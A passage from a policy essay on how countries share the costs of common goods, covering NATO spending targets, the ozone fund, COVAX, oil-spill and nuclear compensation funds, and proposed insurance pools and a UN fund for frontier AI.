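Little would refuse to split the whole cost because it already gets 11 units free. It would agree to split the cost of the last three units, which makes both countries better off.

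An AI arrangement could copy this approach. A country with a strong emergency team would keep paying for it, and members would share costs by agreed percentages only for capacity that nobody would otherwise buy, such as a night shift that can help abroad. This would leave the existing division of costs unfair, but it would give more countries a reason to sign.

### Benefits that each ally keeps

Some of what an army does helps only its own country. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that this strengthens an alliance, because allies who distrust one another or have quarrels of their own keep larger forces than allies without such concerns, and those forces also add to the common defence.

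According to E-International Relations, critics of the idea that small allies exploit large ones argue that large members gain influence over the others, that countries with arms industries earn some of the money back, and that any member can use its forces for its own purposes. An ally that seems to pay too much may therefore be getting more in return.

How much a member's spending protected its allies also depended on the type of force. American nuclear missiles deterred an attack on any member, while soldiers guarding one border were less useful on another. From 1967, NATO planned to rely more on conventional forces and less on early nuclear retaliation. Todd Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the link between a member's size and its burden had since weakened, as one would expect if each country was getting more of the benefit of its own spending.

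Governments will therefore pay more readily for AI response capacity that they can also use at home. A national team that repairs hospital networks in normal times and travels abroad in an emergency would be easier to defend to voters than an international team that spends most of its time waiting. But in a crisis that hits every country, the national team will stay at home.

Restraint offers fewer private benefits, and the largest member may have to do most of it. Zeckhauser, looking back on the theory, gives the example of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits production to keep prices high. Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts. In an AI slowdown, the leading developer or country might also have to restrain itself disproportionately, though Saudi Arabia had the benefit of selling its remaining oil at a higher price.

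### NATO's spending targets

NATO has tried to correct the imbalance with spending targets. In 2014 members set a guideline of spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, which only three met at the time. Most still fell short in 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At The Hague in 2025 the allies promised to reach 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, and the other 1.5% can go to related purposes such as civil preparedness and protecting infrastructure.

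Some NATO allies spent less than 2% of GDP on defence in 2025, final figures show. *Defence Spending* (2026), a review of NATO's July figures by the Estonian think tank ICDS, lists Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%. In March 2026 a NATO report had stated that every ally reached 2% in 2025, according to Defence Matters.

| Estimated core defence spending in 2026 | Allies |
|---|---|
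| Above 3.5% of GDP | Lithuania (5.33%), Estonia (5.11%), Latvia (4.92%), Poland (4.68%), Greece (3.65%) |
| 3–3.5% | Denmark, Norway, Sweden, United States |
| 2–3% | Most others, ten of them only just above 2% |
| Below 2% | Slovenia (1.61%) |

Czechia could also fall below 2% again, and Spain opposes the 5% target. An ally that misses a target faces no formal penalty. It keeps its vote and its protection, and risks only criticism from other allies.

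The European allies and Canada have nevertheless raised their share of NATO's total spending from 30.3% in 2021 to an expected 42.7% in 2026. The 2% target existed for years before most of that increase, so it cannot have been the main cause. According to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*, President Trump has pressed the allies to spend more and hinted that the United States might leave. Olson and Zeckhauser thought such threats would rarely be believable, because the largest ally loses the most by carrying them out. But a president who seems to value the alliance little can make the threat more convincing.

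Fear of Russia probably mattered more. The Baltic states and Poland, among its nearest neighbours, spend the largest shares of their income on defence, while Spain, at the other end of Europe, resists spending more. This is consistent with the 1966 model, in which a country closer to the enemy values defence more, but it means that a country's size is now a poor guide to which allies spend the largest shares. In 2025 the United States accounted for about 60% of the allies' defence spending and 52% of their combined income, a similar ratio to 1960, when the figures were 74% and 63%.

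A percentage target for AI preparedness would be easy to understand and would let voters compare governments, but it would measure spending rather than protection. NATO's official figures do not include progress on the 1.5% for related projects, which makes that part of the promise hard to check. A government with an AI target could similarly count its ordinary computer budget toward it. A promise that others can test, such as a team of 50 engineers ready to leave within a day, would be safer.

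AI also has no equivalent of the Soviet Union or Russia, a common enemy that makes allies want one another to be strong. The two countries whose help would matter most in an AI crisis, the United States and China, see each other's AI as a threat. Middle powers could form an alliance without them, but it would have no dominant member willing to pay for most of the protection.

### How the ozone fund shares costs

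Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries received extra time before they had to make cuts, but China and India still stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for costlier substitutes to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

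Members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, and China and India soon joined the treaty. Only developed countries have to contribute. They divide the total using the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based on national income, with reductions for poorer and heavily indebted countries. No contributor pays more than 22% of the total, so the United States pays a smaller share than its income alone would require, whereas in NATO it pays a larger one.

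The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of poorer countries' compliance, meaning only the extra expense that the treaty causes. If a factory needs $3 million of new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, but would have spent $1.8 million replacing its old machines anyway, the extra expense is $1.2 million. The fund also makes a deduction for foreign ownership, so if a multinational from a rich country owned a quarter of the factory, the grant would fall to $0.9 million.

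This rule gives a poor country a reason to join, because compliance costs it roughly nothing. It also limits what donors pay. The word "agreed" matters because both sides can still argue about what the factory would have done without the treaty.

Seven developed countries, which are donors, and seven developing countries, which are recipients, sit on the committee that approves the ozone fund's grants. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. That is at least ten of the 14 votes, with at least four from each group, so neither group can approve spending alone. The Multilateral Fund explains that donors may also use up to 20% of their contributions for projects they run directly with a country of their choice. This gives them a private benefit of the kind that strengthens alliances.

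### Penalties for staying out and for falling behind

The treaty also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and it limits trade with them in some products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to save money would therefore lose suppliers and customers.

The penalty grew with each new member because outsiders had fewer countries to trade freely with, and once most countries had joined, they had almost none. The trade limits also stopped companies from moving their factories to a non-member and exporting from there. The Protocol now has 198 parties, far more than the three or so that Barrett's model allows when a treaty has no penalties.

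A member that misses its targets usually gets help before punishment. A committee examines the case and recommends how the country can return to compliance. In November 2025 the members went further and suspended North Korea's right to trade with them in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early substitute for CFCs that also harms the ozone layer. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes this as the first such suspension. Nearly four decades without one suggests that most countries wanted to comply, but it may also show that members dislike punishing each other.

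Donors to the ozone fund face less pressure. The secretariat publishes which governments have paid, but it cannot make rich ones pay, and a few have owed money for years. The fund has worked mainly because its largest contributors wanted it to.

### What the fund raised and what it achieved

The fund has raised more than $4 billion since 1991, a small sum for nearly every country to share. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. The fund accounts for only part of this progress, because rich countries made their own cuts and companies developed the substitutes.

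The fund now also pays for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier chemicals but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fund has approved first-stage plans for reducing HFCs in 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million.

Every three years the parties decide how much money the fund needs. A technical panel's estimate gives them a common starting point, much like the known target in the laboratory games. In November 2026 they agreed on much less than the panel recommended.

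| For 2027–2029 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Panel's first estimate, May 2026 | $1.282–1.755 billion |
| Panel's revised estimate, November 2026 | $1.230–1.692 billion |
| Total agreed | $695 million |
| Of which new contributions | $360 million |
| Of which unspent money from earlier years | $335 million |

The agreed total is between 41% and 57% of the revised estimate from allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and new contributions alone are at most 29% of that estimate. Many delegates said the amount did not reflect what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), while the secretariat called the support adequate.

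The donors had a reasonable case, though they may have been free-riding. Members had approved almost $1 billion for the previous three years, and a third of a billion remained unspent. Donors objected that the panel had based its estimates on the amounts countries were allowed to use rather than the amounts they used. The panel had also assumed that 19 developing countries would ratify the HFC limits, which it admitted was optimistic. Recipients replied that their needs were growing and that the estimates left out digital tools and the disposal of old gases.

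An independent estimate forces governments to argue about particular assumptions, even though each side still has an interest in its own figure. An AI fund could use such a panel to cost things that engineers can count, such as payment systems that need new encryption. It would be much less useful for estimating how much to spend against a danger whose probability nobody knows.

### Why ozone was easier than AI

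The rule about incremental costs would work well for AI security. Suppose a hospital in a poor country has to replace a $100,000 machine after six years instead of ten because the machine's encryption is no longer safe. A fund could pay about $40,000 for the four lost years, rather than the full price of a new machine. Equal voting would also help, because countries that worry about others writing AI rules for them could veto the fund's spending.

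Restricting AI development would be harder than restricting CFCs, because the companies that made CFCs could sell something else. A few firms produced most of the world's supply, and they were well placed to make the replacements and sell them to the same customers. The largest, DuPont, supported international limits before the treaty existed. A frontier AI developer that holds back its best model has only weaker models to offer, and its customers may go to a rival.

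The United States, the leading country, also had little temptation to cheat. American officials estimated in the 1980s that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the country than giving up CFCs would cost, even if no other country acted. The United States was like country A in the ten-country example, which gains even if it pays alone. The leaders in AI, by contrast, fear that they would lose a military and economic advantage by showing restraint. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home. They also think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

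Scientists can also detect violations of the ozone treaty from a distance. In 2018 researchers reported that one banned CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. In 2026 the parties were still trying to explain why the air contained more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports implied. Air sampling can't detect a secret AI training run, though a large data centre's electricity use may reveal it.

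Even ozone monitoring has gaps. At their 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new measuring stations, especially in the global South, but reached no decision. Countries that might host the stations worried about legal liability and control over data. Governments would probably worry more about AI inspectors, who would see trade secrets, than about stations that sample air.

Trade limits would work best for AI if members controlled something outsiders needed, such as advanced chips. They would work badly against the United States or China, because most members would lose more from the limits than either country would.

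### How rich countries bought their way past COVAX

COVAX began in 2020, before anyone knew which COVID-19 vaccines would work. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. COVAX planned to invest in many vaccines at once, so that a country whose favourite candidate failed would still receive doses of another. Every participating country was to get enough doses for 20% of its people before any country received more.

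Under COVAX, richer countries would pay for their own doses. They could pay $1.60 a dose upfront and commit to buying, or pay $3.10 upfront and keep the right to refuse a particular vaccine. Donors would pay for 92 poorer economies, but there was no formula for how much each donor owed and no penalty for giving little or nothing. Donors had pledged about $2.4 billion by the end of 2020 and $9.6 billion by June 2021, and much of that money came after rich countries had placed their own orders.

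COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. In September 2021 it lowered its forecast to 1.425 billion. It delivered more than 900 million by the deadline, less than half of the first target, and reached its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021.

The main problem was that countries in the pool could still buy doses directly. Researchers at Duke University found that high-income countries, with about 16% of the world's people, accounted for nearly 60% of the doses that governments had reserved by January 2021. Canada had reserved several doses for each of its citizens and still took deliveries from COVAX that year.

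An example with invented figures shows why pooling was hard to sustain. Six rich countries have 100 million people each, and the rest of the world has 1.4 billion. In the first six months, factories can make 400 million doses, and one dose protects one person. A rich country that buys directly is served first and gets 100 million doses, enough for everyone who lives there.

| Rich countries that buy directly | Their own coverage | Coverage for everyone still in the pool |
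|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 16% |
| 2 | 100% | 11% |
| 3 | 100% | 6% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

At every stage, a rich country does better by leaving the pool, and the pressure to leave grows as others do, because those who wait risk getting nothing. Private protection had a similar effect in the laboratory games, but it only used up money that players could have contributed. Rich countries that bought their own doses also took supply that poorer countries would have received. Each dose is a private good, even though slowing the spread of a disease helps everyone.

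Rich countries' orders helped the rest of the world in one large way, by paying companies to test vaccines and build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Several were shown to work within a year. A few governments therefore paid for the best-shot part of the response, inventing a vaccine, but the world as a whole failed to divide the doses fairly.

COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections rose sharply in India in spring 2021, the government held back exports, and COVAX did not receive regular supplies from the company again until November. Donated doses from rich countries replaced some of the loss, but they often arrived unpredictably and close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly for that reason.

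More people died because of the delay. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had reached the 20% vaccination target by the end of 2021. The estimate comes from a model and depends on uncertain counts of deaths in those countries. COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses, two years later than planned, before it closed at the end of 2023.

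### Reserving a share before the next pandemic

In May 2025 WHO members approved the Pandemic Agreement in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full World Health Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. One part of the agreement is meant to prevent a repeat of the race for doses. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts promising the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices.

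If factories made 400 million doses in the first six months, as in the example above, the WHO would receive 80 million, at least 40 million of them free. That would cover about 6% of the 1.4 billion people outside the rich countries. They would get far less than under an equal division, but they would get some doses even if every rich country bought all it could.

In return, companies would gain access to samples and genetic data from dangerous germs, which they need to develop vaccines. Poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin, want a guarantee of vaccines in exchange for sharing that material quickly. An annex has to settle details such as what the contracts require and who must sign them. Governments were still negotiating the annex in March 2026, with a deadline in May. The agreement cannot be signed until the Assembly adopts the annex, and takes effect only after 60 countries have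 ratified it.

The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, withdrew from the talks and from the WHO. An American company could still sign a contract by itself, but the contract may be worth little if the country where the factory is located bans exports, as India did.

AI companies could make a similar promise about scarce computing power. A developer able to run its best defensive model for 10,000 organisations at once might reserve 2,000 places in a declared emergency, at least 1,000 of them free of charge. Unlike vaccine factories, its computers would already be running when the crisis began, so it could help within hours. Its government could also cut off foreigners within hours, as the US government did in June 2026, so the government would need to make a matching promise.

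The WHO can declare a pandemic emergency and distribute doses, but no international body has recognized authority to do the equivalent for AI. Poorer countries also have less to offer in exchange for help than they do in a pandemic. Vaccine makers need samples from wherever a disease appears, whereas an AI developer can usually study an attack without help from the country that suffered it. Those countries might have to bargain with access to their markets instead, which would give them leverage only if many of them did so together.

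## Compensation funds for oil spills and nuclear accidents

Promises of vaccines or computing power help during an emergency, but people who were hurt or lost money also need compensation afterwards, and the responsible company may not be able to pay. A shipping company with one old tanker can pollute a whole coastline, and a reactor accident can cost more than an electricity company is worth. In both industries, governments make other companies pay much of what the responsible company cannot.

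### Three layers of money for an oil spill

When a tanker spills oil, its owner has to pay even if neither the ship nor the crew was at fault. In return, the owner can normally limit the payment to an amount based on the ship's size. According to a paper for the Interspill conference, owners lose that limit if they caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly while knowing it would probably happen. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude, must have insurance.

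If the shipowner's money runs out, victims can turn to an international fund created by treaty. The IOPC Funds, the London organisation that runs it, collects the money from every company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year (IOPC Funds, 2025). Some countries have also joined a Supplementary Fund, which their own oil receivers pay for.

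The limits are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an IMF unit worth roughly $1.40. According to IOPC Funds, the owner's limit is 4.51 million SDR for a small tanker and almost 90 million for the largest. The first two layers together provide up to 203 million, and all three up to 750 million. Compensation for a spill that caused 300 million SDR of damage would be divided as follows.

| Who pays (millions of SDR) | Small tanker | Very large tanker |
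|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and insurer | 4.5 | 90 |
| Oil receivers in all member countries | 198.5 | 113 |
| Oil receivers in Supplementary Fund countries | 97 | 97 |

In a country that had not joined the Supplementary Fund, victims would go without the last 97 million.

Charging the receivers makes the levy hard to avoid. A shipowner can register a tanker almost anywhere, but the company that receives the oil on shore has to pay regardless of where the oil came from. Member countries demand proof of insurance from every large tanker that enters their ports, including those registered in non-member countries. A poor country with no large importer pays nothing, yet the fund covers its coast. The fund also reimburses reasonable clean-up costs, so a government that acts quickly can get some of its money back.

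The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled almost 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Compensation for a spill was then limited to 135 million SDR, or about €185 million. The fund feared that claims would exceed this limit, so at first it paid only half of each approved claim. From 2003 it could pay in full, because the French government and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, agreed to wait until everyone else had been paid. The fund and the owner's insurer eventually paid about €130 million on almost 6,000 claims, with only about €13 million coming from the insurer. French courts later held Total liable for further damages outside the scheme.

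### Sharing the cost of a nuclear accident between countries

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes governments contribute when an accident in one member country exceeds the money available there, which must normally be at least 300 million SDR. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* page gives the formula. Each country owes 300 SDR for every megawatt of heat its reactors can produce. The members then raise another 10% of that total and divide it by their shares of the United Nations budget. For country *i*, with reactor capacity *kᵢ* and UN rate *uᵢ*, the contribution is

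300*kᵢ* + 0.1 × 300*K* × *uᵢ*/*U*,

where *K* is the members' total capacity and *U* the sum of their UN rates. Suppose the convention had only three members.

| Country | Capacity (megawatts of heat) | UN rate | Contribution (millions of SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 300,000 | 22% | 98.8 |
| E | 100,000 | 5% | 32.0 |
| F | 0 | 3% | 1.2 |

This example leaves out the real convention's cap on what a country owes for an accident elsewhere. Countries with reactors would pay more than 90% of the total, mostly because they create the risk. Country F pays a little because an accident in a neighboring country could harm its people too.

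A separate European convention puts more weight on ability to pay. The operator covers at least €700 million, and the operator's government covers up to €500 million more (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). All the members then provide a final €300 million, with 65% of it based on reactor capacity and 35% on GDP.

Under both conventions, taxpayers pay into the shared layer, unlike in the oil system, though a government can pass the cost on. A 2007 US law requires the government to recover its contribution for many foreign accidents from American companies that supply the nuclear industry.

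### When every American reactor owner pays

In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because insurers would cover only a small part of a possible disaster. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped a reactor owner's liability and promised government money for damage beyond what private insurance covered. Congress later replaced most of that promise with a charge on the whole industry.

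Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every covered reactor have to contribute, wherever the accident happened. Economists call this a retrospective premium because the owners pay it after the accident instead of every year beforehand. The two layers together provide more than $16 billion, or roughly $165 million for each of 95 reactors.

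The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take almost seven years, and victims might have to wait. Congress would have to approve any payment above the liability limit, and the act specifies no source for that money.

No accident has ever required the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million in today's dollars, well within the limits of the private insurance. It is therefore untested whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay promptly for a competitor's mistake.

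The shared bill gives each owner a reason to watch the others, but probably a weak one. If the chance of a very large accident were one in 1,000 a year, the expected charge would be only about $165,000 per reactor a year. Owners probably worry more that one bad accident would turn the public and regulators against every plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect plants, with many of its inspectors borrowed from other plants. It grades each plant and shows the results to the other companies' chief executives.

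Insurers also put some pressure on nuclear plant owners to reduce risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those it rates as riskier. Each owner therefore doesn't have to check all the others' plants itself, work that would mostly benefit its competitors.

### Insurance and bonds for frontier developers

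AI companies are in a somewhat similar position to the early reactor builders. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI from their policies, and that generative AI fails outright three of the nine tests they use to decide whether a risk is insurable. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflict over who pays.

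Several proposals adapt the layered system of compensation used for nuclear power. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, have the industry run a pool for recurring smaller losses, and leave the worst losses to the federal government. The industry would have a smaller obligation than under Price-Anderson, because other companies would not help pay for a catastrophe.

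*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a narrower requirement. Only the few companies at the frontier would need insurance, but each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. A company could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Conversations with insurers suggested that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual price of 6–10%, so $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

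Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to create a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers if developers did not form one. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) expects a mutual to enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

Catastrophe bonds could raise money from outside investors, who would set cash aside in return for yearly payments from AI developers, but lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers with worse safety ratings pay more. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that investors would demand a return of 10–14% a year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then raise $350–500 million.

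The bonds would cover at most 0.4% of the damage from a catastrophe as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage. Investors would also lose their money just as AI shares were falling, which makes the bonds less attractive than earthquake bonds. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) add in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that developers know far more about the danger than investors do, so somebody would still have to set standards and inspect the companies.

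### Making competitors pay the remainder

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) sets out the most developed plan for an industry pool. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The plan is based on the American system in which insurers cover the customers of a failed insurer.

The plan would first have a court decide under ordinary law whether the developer was liable. If the damages exceeded what it could pay, the other developers would divide the remainder according to how risky each was. A formula could estimate that risk from each developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. A developer that lowered its measured risk would owe less when a competitor could not pay its damages in full.

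Friedman expects developers to respond by watching one another. They might agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits, share tools that make models safer, or form a mutual insurer like those that many large American law firms own. A law setting up the system could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. If developers bought catastrophe insurance, the shared charge would apply only after that insurance ran out.

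Choosing when the others start to pay is difficult. Waiting until the responsible company has nothing left gives it the strongest incentive to be careful. But bankruptcy could interrupt useful safety work, or let a less careful company hire the staff and buy the models. Friedman therefore also considers having the others pay once costs reach a fixed dollar amount or a share of the company's resources, or when a public authority decides. If the company survived, it could repay the others over time and lose access to government grants.

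### A charge based on computing power

Suppose an AI agent causes $50 billion of damage in several countries. The developer responsible can pay $18 billion before it goes bankrupt, and a fund charges the other developers for the remaining $32 billion in proportion to their computing power.

| Developer | Share of computing power | Pays if all belong ($ billion) | Pays if S and T escape ($ billion) |
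|---|---|---|---|
| P, American | 40% | 16 | 21.3 |
| Q, American | 20% | 8 | 10.7 |
| R, American, responsible | 20% | 18 | 18 |
| S, Chinese | 15% | 6 | 0 |
| T, small, publishes its models | 5% | 2 | 0 |

S would pay nothing if China stays out of the fund, and T would pay nothing if the fund charges only large developers, as the oil fund charges only large receivers of oil. T's exemption may be more worrying, because criminals can download its models, remove the safeguards and run them on their own machines. P might also avoid paying by moving its computers to a non-member country or dividing them among subsidiaries. The oil fund prevents this kind of splitting by adding together the oil that related companies receive.

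Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. A company that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model needs fewer chips but may end up with a system almost as capable. And a developer that doubles its spending on safety still owes the same contribution to the fund, unless the formula also includes inspection results.

An AI fund modelled on the oil system could collect charges where people use AI instead of where developers train it. Cloud companies and other large sellers in each member country could pay according to the AI computing they sold there. American and Chinese developers would then contribute through their sales even if their governments refused to join. The charge would still not cover models that people run on their own computers, and customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

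Governments could also require insurance from any developer that sells in their market, as ports do for tankers. The requirement would cover foreign developers, which matters because most frontier developers are in two countries. Like requiring developers to post a bond before they sell, it would work only for a large market or a group of small ones.

### When nobody can prove what AI did

Harm from AI is harder to trace than harm from a nuclear accident or an oil spill, where it is usually clear which reactor has failed and chemists can often match the oil to a ship. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company may be liable, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which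 campaigns for stricter AI rules, points out that often only the developer has access to the evidence victims need.

The institute's model law would hold developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. They would still need to show that the AI system caused the harm. A fund can ease that burden by paying before anyone knows whose system it was. The oil fund can compensate victims of a spill from an unidentified tanker, provided they show that the oil came from a tanker. An AI fund could likewise pay when an AI agent had clearly attacked a hospital but investigators could not tell who had built the agent.

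The no-fault scheme that COVAX ran with the WHO and UNICEF is another precedent. It compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to sue the manufacturer, even in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could pay automatically after a measurable event, such as a power cut lasting a set number of hours. It would pay quickly but sometimes compensate people AI had not harmed, and the industry would object to covering ordinary power cuts.

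Tran also warns that a fund backed by governments could subsidise AI companies, an objection that applies less to vaccines because they protect the public. An industry levy largely meets this objection for losses the industry can afford, but not for an event like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to the figure Friedman uses. Governments would pay for most of such a disaster whether or not they had promised to, so they may as well require premiums and inspections from AI companies in advance.

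### Whether a fund makes developers careless

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a fund most weakens companies' incentive to prevent accidents when it charges a flat levy, such as the fixed amount per barrel that American oil companies pay. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so strict regulation is needed to make up for the missing financial incentive.

The earlier example shows why a shared charge need not have that effect. If R could reduce the chance of the $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, the total gain would average $500 million. R would gain only $180 million of that, because it cannot lose more than the $18 billion it has. Without a fund, the other $32 billion of the loss would fall on the victims, who have no say in what R does. A fund would shift that loss to the other four developers, who would then gain $320 million from R's precaution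 and could press R to take it or help pay for it.

If the others had to start paying after the first $5 billion, R's own gain from the precaution would fall to $50 million. Friedman replies that competitors would then have more reason to watch R. That is true, but R still makes the decision, and it may hide its problems from competitors. Each competitor would also prefer to leave the watching to another. A mutual with its own inspectors could solve both problems if R trusted it with secrets that R would never show P.

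The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that insurers would make AI safer. They think insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage developers to reduce risk. Insurers sometimes find it cheaper to help customers avoid lawsuits than accidents. In reply, the institute accepts that insurance would need careful rules to succeed. One such rule is strict liability, which makes legal manoeuvres less useful because a company must pay whether or not it was careless.

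Even a well-designed charge has little effect on a developer close to bankruptcy, because the developer has almost nothing left to lose. Such a company might release an unsafe model in a gamble to save itself. An insurer could refuse to renew the company's cover, but that would stop the release only if the law barred uninsured developers from operating.

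## The proposed UN fund for AI and shared safety research

The oil and nuclear schemes collect money by law. The UN cannot tax AI companies or rich governments, so its plan to build basic AI capacity in poorer countries depends on donations. Shared research on AI safety also relies on volunteers, but it has made much more progress, partly because it costs far less.

### What the UN set up in 2025

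In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to study and discuss civilian uses of AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years and publish one main report a year. They assess evidence without prescribing policy, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

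The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, confirm that the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The UN office that serves both bodies had secured only a handful of posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*. This disclosure helps, but a company that pays for the staff who work on a report on AI risks still has an interest in what the report says.

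The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It was meant for discussion, so it ended with a summary by the two co-chairs and no binding decisions. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, counts 170 countries at the meeting. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Their attendance may help in a crisis, because officials who have never met their foreign counterparts are unlikely to know whom to call.

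The Panel presented its first report in Geneva, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will consult governments on priorities they might agree on. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue either body.

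Finlay, who helped lead the safety discussions, wants a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel. That fund also relies on voluntary contributions from governments, so copying it would not remove free-riding. But travel and meetings are cheap enough for a few willing governments to cover.

### The $3 billion target

In Geneva, Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI and several other initiatives, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) list in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The most detailed plan for the fund was published a year earlier, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Under that plan, the fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity obtain computing power, data, trained staff and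 models they can adapt. It would also help them write national AI strategies, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

The plan called for an initial $1–3 billion to support a group of countries for two to four years. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Fortune reported in October, or about $3 billion every five days, though some of that is for warehouses and other non-AI spending.

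The $3 billion target is large by UN standards, since the organisation's entire regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion. But if the money were shared equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get only about $33 million, or $8 million a year for four years.

In July Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues' *Guterres*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, when the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, and coverage of the summit mentioned no pledges. The summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Because the appeal was addressed to all of them, each donor can wait for the others to give. Guterres leaves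 office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

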